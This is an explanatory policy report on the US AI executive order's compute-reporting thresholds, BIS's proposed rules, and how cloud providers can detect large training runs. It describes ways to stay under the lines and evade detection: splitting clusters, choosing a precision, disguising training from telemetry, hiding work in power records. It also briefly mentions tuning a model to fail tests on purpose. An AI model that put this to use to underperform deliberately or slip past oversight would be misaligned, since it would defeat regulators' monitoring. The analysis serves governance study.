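The first three subjects come almost word for word from Biden's order. BIS presented the fourth as part of the order too, but section 4.2(a)(i) contains only the first three. BIS had already used the phrase about national security in the cloud customer rule. That phrase, together with a statement that the questions "may not be limited to" the four subjects, would have let BIS ask a developer almost anything about a model's risks.

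The list emphasizes protection as much as danger because anyone who steals a finished model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. A developer may also own weights that are held on a cloud provider's machines.

None of the four subjects deals with hardware. In the preamble, BIS mentioned the order's requirement to report the location and computing power of clusters, but it left this out of the regulatory text. The list of subjects was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked for this information. But the text did not describe what a company that owned a cluster and trained no models would have to disclose.

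### A run planned for September

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and, early that year, an American company planned a training run above the threshold, from 1 September to 30 November. The dates for BIS's actions are invented, because the rule set none.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company's notice covers plans until 15 October, so it includes the run |
| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
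| 22 May | Answers due |
| 2 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| 16 June | Revised answer due |
| 20 June | BIS asks the company to clarify a point |
| 27 June | Clarification due |
| 15 July | Second notice, covering plans until 15 January 2026; the run is still on the list |
| 1 September | Training starts |
| 15 October | Third notice, with training under way |
| 30 November | Training ends |
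| 15 January 2026 | Fourth notice, if the company must report activity in the quarter just ended |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | Seven quarterly affirmations, if the company plans nothing new |

BIS would have heard about this run four and a half months before it started, and would have had the company's security plans by late May, in time to ask about weaknesses in them. The rule gave at least about three months' warning of a run planned well ahead, but a run planned at short notice could start before BIS heard about it. If the company had decided on 16 July to start in August, it would not have had to tell BIS until 15 October, when the training might have been nearly over.

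The red-team test results are a bigger problem, because the company could not have tested the finished model before December and the rule tied BIS's questions to a notice of reportable activity. In the preamble, BIS wrote that companies would report activities that "occurred during that quarter" as well as planned ones. On that reading, the company would have sent a fourth notice in January 2026, BIS would have asked for the test results, and the answers would have arrived in February at the earliest. But in the regulatory text, BIS asked only for activities that a company "engages in" or plans. A company that had finished its run and planned no other could have read this as permission to send an affirmation in January, which would not have prompted any questions. BIS could perhaps have got the results by asking the company to clarify its earlier answers, but that is a stretch.

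Either way, the company could have released the model in December, before BIS saw how it had performed. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The quarterly timetable would not have guaranteed this if a company tested and released a model quickly.

### Cloud providers as cluster owners

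BIS's press release described the developer and cluster rule as a requirement for AI developers and cloud providers, which made it easy to confuse with the cloud customer rule. The developer and cluster rule would have required cloud providers to report on what they built, bought or trained, but not on their customers.

An American provider that expected to finish a cluster above the limits in Ohio in September, for example, would have had to include it in its notice of 15 April and then answer BIS's questions, which would presumably have covered the cluster's location and power. The same would have applied even if the machines were to stand idle or run weather forecasts. The provider would not have had to tell BIS who was going to rent them.

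Who reported a training run would have depended on the customer. If a French company signed up in October to train a covered model in Ohio, the provider would have had 15 calendar days to report the customer and the run under the cloud customer rule. If an American start-up trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the start-up would have reported the run in its own quarterly notice, and the provider would have filed nothing about it. BIS could have matched that run to the cluster only if the start-up disclosed where it was training, and its answers on the first subject of questioning might not have included the location.

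BIS did not define possession, so a customer that rents an entire cluster for six months might count as having come into possession of it. If renting counted, the customer and the provider would both have had to report the same cluster.

### The government's reasons and its estimates

BIS justified the reports as a way to study the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military and related programs. It wanted to assess the supply, reliability and security of the models those companies might use, and whether the government had to invest in countermeasures against dangerous models.

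Officials described the purpose differently in public. Raimondo and Buchanan had talked about safety data in January, and Rozman-Kendler had told Congress about guardrails that would let developers "perform their work with confidence". The purposes overlap, but a survey of industrial capacity would not normally ask whether a product can copy itself. BIS's surveys mostly cover employment, finances, production and supply chains, with a few non-standard questions for industries that need them, whereas most of the AI survey would have been non-standard questions.

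When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It expected the number to grow, though it could raise the thresholds to slow the growth. The range is oddly wide given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers eight months earlier. Either the developers' answers had not shown how many companies exceeded the thresholds, or BIS did not want to reveal what they said.

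BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks' work for one person every quarter. BIS did not explain the figure. It had estimated 20 minutes for a cloud provider's report on a foreign customer's training run. The developer's report would have been much longer, with test results and answers to follow-up questions, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

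BIS planned to collect the reports under the paperwork clearance it already held for industrial surveys. It also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses, reasoning that no small business could afford the computing power.

### Confidentiality

BIS promised to treat everything that companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the DPA. That section bars the government from publishing or disclosing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. The president would not have needed a company's consent to release its information on those grounds.

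Other agencies could have seen the reports despite this protection. The order called for information to go to the federal government as a whole, and Rozman-Kendler testified that Commerce uses survey data together with "interagency partners". BIS's industrial surveys usually begin with a request from another agency, such as the Department of Defense or NASA. The proposal does not list the agencies that would see the AI reports.

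On its web page for industrial surveys, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also assures companies that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it regards any forecasts as speculative and uses them only for aggregate statistics. It did not repeat these assurances in the AI proposal. The one about forecasts would have suited the proposal poorly, because BIS mainly wanted the quarterly notice to give each company's forecast of its next training run, and with at most 15 companies reporting, aggregate statistics would have hidden little.

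BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it. A single database of every leading American developer's training plans, test failures and security measures would have been a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Yet under the draft, each company would have had to start by emailing BIS its plans for the next six months.

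## What did the computing thresholds catch?

For most models, President Biden's order set the reporting threshold so high that no publicly known model reached it while the order was in force. The first model known to reach it came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

### The lines in the order and in the proposal

Section 4.2(b) of the White House order contains provisional thresholds that would apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others. Developers would have to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers or decimals). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners would have to report a cluster if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by a network running at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical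 maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ thresholds in its proposed rule for developers and clusters but changed several of the conditions attached to them.

| | Order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
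| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
| Cluster site | One data center | No condition |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Multiplying two numbers and adding a third | Not specified | Two operations |

Under the order, an owner could have stayed below the cluster threshold by dividing the machines between two neighboring data centers. BIS tried to close that loophole by dropping the single-site condition, but its draft still required "data center networking" between the machines and did not say whether a cable between two sites would count. BIS also raised the network speed threshold, which would have excluded some clusters. Links of 200 Gbit/s, common in clusters of Nvidia's A100 (the chip before the H100), are fast enough to meet the order's threshold but not BIS's. BIS gave no reason for either change.

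When many of a model's weights are zero, recent Nvidia chips can skip the multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity. Nvidia calculates its headline speeds as if the chips skip half the work. Developers rarely train large models this way, so it made sense for BIS to leave sparsity out.

The threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, was the easiest to cross. A hundred H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would reach it in about a month. By July 2024, only one publicly known model had crossed any of the order's model thresholds, and it crossed this one, according to an estimate cited in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, were unsure that the threshold made sense. Specialized biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the computing that general-purpose models do, so many laboratories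 could cross a threshold low enough to be useful. Data quality also affects these tools much more than it affects general-purpose models.

### What counts as one operation

In its draft, BIS counted a multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C), the step that makes up most of training, as two operations, "consistent with industry conventions". The order had left this open, so a developer could have halved its total by counting each step as one operation. It could have reported a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.9 × 10²⁶, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

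The same convention underlies the speeds that chip makers advertise and the usual way of estimating a run in advance. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a language model needs about six operations per parameter. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

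6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

almost exactly the figure that Morrison Foerster's lawyers quoted for it. By the same formula, a model with a trillion parameters would cross 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler recommend an estimate of this kind, from the model's design and the amount of data.

Neither the order nor the proposal specifies how precise the numbers must be. This matters little for the model line, since an operation on 8-bit numbers and one on 16-bit numbers each count once. For the cluster line it matters a great deal, because chips handle shorter numbers faster. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and at twice that on 8-bit numbers, and sparsity doubles both figures. A cluster at the line could therefore have:

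- about 101,000 H100s, counting at 16 bits;
- about 51,000, counting at 8 bits, or at 16 bits with sparsity;
- about 25,000, counting at 8 bits with sparsity.

Morrison Foerster's estimate of 50,000 chips probably comes from one of the two counts that give 51,000. BIS excluded sparsity from the calculation but let owners choose the precision, which could change the result by a factor of two. Export-control rules avoid this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This measure is called total processing performance, and the remote access rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million.

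### How long it takes to reach 10²⁶

The size of a training run, in operations, is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that peak achieved in practice, and the running time in seconds. In Heim and Koessler's example, one A100 running at peak speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a run at the model threshold would take one A100 about 530,000 weeks.

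A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters never sustain that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40 percent of peak, a reasonable assumption for a large run, the same cluster would take 29 days.

Smaller clusters only need more time. With 32,500 H100s running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent of peak, the total is

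32,500 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.0003 × 10²⁶,

which is just over the model line. Yet the cluster's peak speed is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, less than a third of the cluster line.

| H100 chips | Peak speed at 16 bits (operations per second) | Days to reach 10²⁶ at 40 percent of peak | Above the cluster line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,250 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 180 | No |
| 32,500 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 90 | No |
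| 65,000 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 45 | No |
| 101,100 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 29 | Yes |
| 130,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 22.5 | Yes |

Anyone willing to train for more than a month could therefore have produced a reportable model on a cluster that did not have to be reported. This would not have mattered much for American developers, because they had to report the run itself. The cluster threshold mostly identified owners who could produce such a model quickly. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could complete about twelve runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

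Cost was a bigger barrier than time. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, assuming the developer rents H100s at $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Their figure implies that the chips run at about 70 percent of peak performance. At 40 percent, the run needs some 70 million chip-hours and costs about $126 million at the same hourly price, not counting staff or experiments.

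### The interim test for foreign customers

The order had a different test for the reports that cloud providers would file on foreign customers. Until Commerce set its own conditions, section 4.2(c)(iii) treated a model as potentially useful to hackers if it required more than 10²⁶ operations "and is trained on a computing cluster" that met the order's cluster test (a single data center, a network of over 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second). On the plain wording, a foreign customer's run counted only if it crossed both the model and cluster thresholds, while an American had to report on crossing either one.

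The run on 32,500 H100s would not have met this test. It uses enough operations, but the cluster is too slow at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. The cluster exceeds the speed threshold, at 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, only if one counts 8-bit operations with sparsity, which is hard to reconcile with the words "for training AI". A French company could therefore have rented those chips from an American provider for three months and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without meeting the test. An American start-up would have had to report the same run.

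A foreign customer could also have divided a larger run between two data centers. The lower threshold for biological models did not apply, since it appears only in the test for developers. These gaps are odd in a provision about foreign attackers. They may be a drafting accident, as the order does not explain why it includes the cluster condition.

BIS could have closed the gaps in the computing thresholds, because its cloud customer rule left the technical conditions open. In its comment on that rule, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) recommended that BIS set a computing threshold for "large" models and adjust it over time. A threshold based only on operations would have been harder on providers, who know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long but can only estimate how many operations the chips performed.

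### How many models and clusters were over the lines

No model in the data of the research organization Epoch AI passed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 or 2024. The first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). BIS had written in its 2024 proposal that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

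If the developer and cluster rule had been in force in 2024, xAI would presumably have had to report its planned Grok-3 training run months before the model's release.

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. It put only two above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, and it labeled the Claude figure speculative. It put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵. If a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch estimates the count from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models with known counts, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could move GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ or Claude Opus 4 below it.

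For 2026, Epoch has a projection from May 2025. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with about 10 if investment stalled and about 80 if it boomed. Epoch counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one and leaves out models that developers never reveal, so the number of runs BIS would have heard about could be higher.

It is hard to tell how close the projection came. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch also finds that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, so a run several times the size of Grok 4's should have appeared by then. One probably has, but its developer has not published enough for anyone to measure it. Or developers may have used their added computing for other things. Without mandatory reports, outsiders cannot easily find out which.

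Clusters are even harder to count. The closest thing to an official figure for 2023 and 2024 is BIS's estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Musk announced in September 2024 that xAI had switched on 100,000 H100s in Memphis. Those chips peak at 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, about one percent below the cluster threshold, and at almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. Whether the best-known cluster of 2024 was reportable therefore depended on which precision was used in the calculation, a choice BIS had left to the owner.

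By 2026, clusters at the cluster threshold were no longer exceptional. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is enough for about twenty clusters at the threshold, though some of those chips surely went to smaller installations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024.

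### The case for counting operations

The number of operations is known in advance, and Heim and Koessler point out other advantages. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model or its data, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. It is also somewhat related to danger. Models trained with more operations predict text more accurately, models that predict text more accurately are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler concede that the number is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

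Heim and Koessler want regulators to use computing thresholds only as a first filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold, and the safety measures required of developers would depend on tests of the models themselves. European law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. Heim and Koessler thought the threshold in Biden's order was well suited to being a first filter because crossing it triggered only reporting requirements.

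The order's threshold caught nothing at first because it was set above the largest existing models, where the next generation would be. Nobody yet knew what next-generation models could do. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, among the largest models of the time.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, saw the absence of covered models as a sign of misplaced priorities. At the time, she headed the research lab at Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. She thought officials were guarding against dangers they assumed would appear at some future scale while neglecting the harms of models already in use. She concluded that thresholds as governments had set them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and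 because no one can predict well which abilities will appear at which size.

The first complaint is weak against a reporting rule, because the government had other ways to deal with existing models and reporting the next one takes little effort. The argument about a changing relationship is stronger. Heim and Koessler accept much of it, but they expected any change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust.

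### Getting the same ability from fewer operations

Better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. Hyperdimensional's essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* mentions one technique said to save up to 10 percent, and notes that some of the smaller tricks researchers publish almost weekly can be combined. Ten independent savings of 10 percent would cut the total by about 65 percent. If the operations needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it.

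A developer with a more efficient training method usually spends the same money on a better model rather than building last year's model more cheaply, so the strongest models remain among the largest. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its defense on this point, noting that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing. Efficiency gains therefore weaken the threshold more as a measure of danger than as a way to find the leading models. The threshold can miss models that catch up later with less computing. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best openly downloadable model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If such a model can be trained below the threshold, a report on the leading model gives officials about half a year's warning before hackers can download something similar.

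Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, speeds this up because it takes far fewer operations than training the large model did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as highly effective for passing reasoning skills to much smaller models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that for models with up to 14 billion parameters, distillation usually beats reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, and costs much less. Both compare ways of training small models, and neither shows that a small model can match the large one it learned from. Also, 14 billion parameters is below the "tens of billions" in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

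A distilled model also needs a teacher model, and if the teacher was the first of its kind, its developer would probably have crossed the threshold and reported. The reporting gap is widest for foreign customers, who could rent a modest number of American chips, distill a downloadable model that someone else had trained, and stay far below 10²⁶ operations.

If a company fine-tuned an existing model, BIS's rule would have counted only the operations in the company's own run, not those used in the original training. Epoch estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can download, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in pretraining, the long first phase of training.

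### Computing after pretraining

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore fine-tuning because it usually took about 1 percent as many operations as pretraining and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. Developers also repeat it too often to measure it each time. Reinforcement learning has since made this advice obsolete for some models. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and programming tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that worked. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company said it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

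BIS was ahead of the researchers here because it counted reinforcement learning as training. But the duty applied to any run above 10²⁶ operations, and a run was "any process" by which a model learns. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but a lawyer could argue that these are two processes and that each is below it. The order's wording leaves less room for this argument because it counts all the computing used to train the model, and the EU's AI Act leaves even less because it refers to a "cumulative" amount.

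Such questions are one reason Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* asked policymakers to define more clearly how to count operations. Cohere had an interest, since a broad or vague threshold might have covered its own models, but the request was reasonable. BIS clarified only how to count multiplication and addition.

Developers can also have a model do more computing each time someone uses it, for example by working through a problem at length or making many attempts and keeping the best one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that for hard reasoning tasks such computing is roughly interchangeable with training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how laws treat computing at the time of use, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations may need only 10²⁴ if the model does heavy computing in use. It cites no experiment that establishes this hundredfold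 ratio.

The ratio determines whether a regulator can allow for the effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training would, and suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a margin. That would cover much of the estimated range. If the true factor is a hundred, a threshold low enough to allow for it would include a great many harmless models.

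Epoch's practice is some evidence that the relationship between training computing and test scores has loosened. When nothing better is available, Epoch infers a conventional model's number of training operations from its test scores. It does not do this for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also reflect the computing they use to answer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month BIS proposed its rule. Heim and Koessler had forecast a gradual shift, but this one came rather quickly.

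Running AI models at scale takes a lot of hardware, which the cluster threshold covered. *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that the laws and proposals it compared all count training operations and impose no duties on computing used to run models. The 2023 order came closer to covering that use, because owners had to report a large cluster whatever ran on it. It would still have missed some use, because one user's questions can run on a few machines and a company can spread its users over many small sites with no fast network between them. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole.

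### Measuring performance instead

If operations are a poor measure of danger, regulators could measure what models do. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of a Washington think tank, urged BIS to do this in a comment on 11 October 2024, citing Hooker. It supported collecting data on the industry, but argued that some models trained with enormous amounts of computing are harmless, while smaller, better ones could be dangerous. It wanted BIS to base thresholds on performance and change them as models improved. Such thresholds would match draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, which recommended judging models by their capabilities.

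A performance threshold could have given BIS the advance notice it wanted only if developers could reliably forecast test results, which Heim and Koessler doubt. Tests are also easier to game than a count of training operations. A company can choose tests that its model fails or tune the model to do badly on them, whereas cutting the number of operations generally makes the model worse. The comment does not address these problems.

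Computing thresholds and performance tests fit together better than the comment suggests. Under BIS's proposal, a developer above the threshold would have had to hand over its red-team results, so the government would still have judged the model by its performance. The weakness is that a model below the threshold could have had dangerous abilities, and nobody would have had to test it or tell BIS. A second rule could require a report whenever a developer's own tests show a dangerous ability, whatever the size of the training run. That would depend on developers testing small models and reporting the results honestly.

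### Moving the line

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time, as more models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch's median projection for 2030 is 235. A quarterly form that a handful of companies could fill in would by then be routine paperwork, and officials would have to pick out the few reports worth reading.

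Both Biden's order and BIS's proposal provided for updates, and most participants in the debate want them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to plan for changing the measure itself as well as the number. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, so that it keeps covering models with the same abilities, but also a reason to raise it, because cheaper training brings in start-ups and universities that can't easily afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler call for a review at least every couple of months, which would be difficult for BIS, since it did not propose its first rule for developers until September 2024.

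An automatic rule would adjust the threshold more quickly. Heim and Koessler mention one that keeps it at one tenth of the largest training run to date. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the order's 10²⁶. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, it would pass 10²⁶ about five months later and keep rising. But officials would need to know the size of the largest run to apply the rule. Developers have become less forthcoming, so officials could probably learn it only from mandatory reports.

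## Can a cloud provider tell when a customer is training a large model?

A cloud provider can tell from its sales records whether a customer has rented enough chips for a very large training run. It can probably also tell from routine measurements whether those chips are training a model. It cannot see what the model is learning or what the finished model will be able to do. Providers' ability to detect training mattered for the cloud customer rule because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have learned about foreign customers' training runs only from providers.

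### What the provider knows

To bill correctly, a provider has to record the number and type of chips each customer rented, the kind of network, the data center and how many hours the chips were rented. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it is highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify the records of chips or hours. Names, physical addresses and IP addresses are easier to fake.

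Providers also record power draw, how busy each chip is, and how much data moves between machines, so that they can find faults and plan capacity. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in the winter of 2023–24 and found that they often collected such data already. The volume can be large. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) analyzes one month of chip readings from Perlmutter, a government-funded supercomputer in California, covering 75,703 jobs.

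How much a provider can measure depends on the service it sells. Usually the provider runs its own software beneath the customer's and can use it to read the chips' performance counters. A customer who rents "bare metal" machines installs all the software, so the provider can measure only billing, power use and network traffic. Large AI customers normally have whole machines to themselves, so some of the biggest training runs may be among the hardest to measure from inside the machine.

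Customers expect their code, training data and model weights to stay private, and providers promise not to look at them except to keep the service running or when the law requires it. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware to prevent even the provider from reading the customer's work. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware could one day let customers prove a single fact, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else, but they say nobody has yet fully validated this in commercial use.

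| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and bill | Chips, network, hours, location | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Service measurements | Power draw, chip activity, traffic between machines | Usually, but less on bare metal | Roughly how much it did, and probably whether it was training |
| The customer's content | Code, data, weights | No, by design | Which model it trained, and on what |

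### From chip-hours to operations

Providers bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that chip-hours convert easily into operations:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's software achieves. The "GPU utilization" figure on most monitoring screens instead shows the share of time the chip was doing any work, so it can be 100 percent for a chip running at a third of its peak speed.

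Suppose BIS had set the reporting line at 10²⁶ operations, and a foreign company signed a contract for 36,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. At peak speed on 16-bit numbers, without a pause, the chips would perform

36,000 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.77 × 10²⁶ operations.

Real training runs don't get close to the chips' theoretical peak performance, so the provider has to multiply that peak by its guess at utilization. That guess can determine whether the run has to be reported.

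| Utilization | Estimated operations | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 30% | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 36.1% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | At the line |
| 40% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Two honest providers could reach opposite answers about this contract. Even specialists use different figures. Lennart Heim, who worked on much of this research, co-wrote one 2024 paper that assumes 34 percent and another whose cost estimate implies about 70 percent.

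The arithmetic is also easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization would take around 60,000 H100s. By the formula above, 38,000 would be enough, and 60,000 would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

A provider can be certain only about customers with too few chips to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit numbers, reaching that total in 90 days takes at least about 13,000 H100s running at full speed. Shorter number formats require fewer chips. The A100's peak speed, for example, ranges from 19.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the bill does not record which format the customer uses.

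Once training has started, the provider can measure some of what it would otherwise have to guess. The counters in the Perlmutter study include the activity of the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI training, and a provider could use them to estimate utilization directly. More detailed tools slow software down too much. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, note that one monitoring proposal relied on an Nvidia programming tool that makes software take 13 to 54 times as long to run.

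Power draw is a poor substitute for counting operations, because the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on A100s and estimated how much undeclared work an operator could do without it showing in the power record. In the worst case, the operator could hide 1.16 times as much work as the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the undeclared work may use a faster format. It fell to 0.059 when the inspector had extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work. These figures assume an operator who is trying to deceive, and an ordinary customer's power draw would reveal more.

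None of these measurements would have helped with the first report under the cloud customer rule, which was due 15 days after signing, often before the chips had done any work. The provider would have had only the contract, the formula and whatever the customer told it.

Even a perfect count doesn't distinguish training a large model from the customer's other work. The 36,000 chips might spend 90 days training one large model, training ten smaller ones, or answering questions from users of an existing model. To know which, the provider has to work out what the chips are doing.

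### Telling training from other work

When many chips train a model together, they compute, exchange results and update the weights in each step, and every chip waits for the slowest before the next step begins. As a result, power draw and network traffic rise and fall in a regular cycle across thousands of chips, often around once a second in large runs.

Inference, or answering users' questions, is less regular than training because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier research in cloud data centers, which found that at peak, training left about 3 percent of the available power unused and inference left about 21 percent.

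Early attempts to exploit such differences used data from a research computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided 3,430 labeled jobs, with one-minute samples of readings such as chip activity, memory use and temperature. Heim and colleagues report that software trained on the MIT data was 95 percent accurate at telling AI jobs apart by the design of the model, which is a different problem from telling training from inference. They also caution that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

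In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari studied training more directly. They ran 1,404 jobs, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. They read nine standard counters, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Reading these counters does not measurably slow the customer's work or reveal anything about its code or data. Their software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. It did worse on new kinds of disguised training, with a detection rate between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest cases.

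Even a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would produce many false alarms, because a provider has far more ordinary customers than customers training large models. If it checked 10,000 customers who were not training anything, and the rate held, it would wrongly flag about 300. If it first used billing records to pick out the 20 customers with enough chips to come near the reporting threshold, it would expect to wrongly flag fewer than one. Customer size is therefore the better first test, and the classifier is most useful for deciding which of a few large customers to ask.

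*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a way to identify workloads without using the chip's own counters. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, the H100's successor, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of other work. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. It could distinguish training mainly by the pattern of power use when the chip updates the weights. A provider has little need for such probes because it can trust readings from its own machines, but they would be more useful to an inspector who did not trust the provider.

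A single power meter for a whole building may be enough to show that someone inside is training a model. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the one-second rhythm of training in simulated data-center power. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. They based the training half of their simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real facility.

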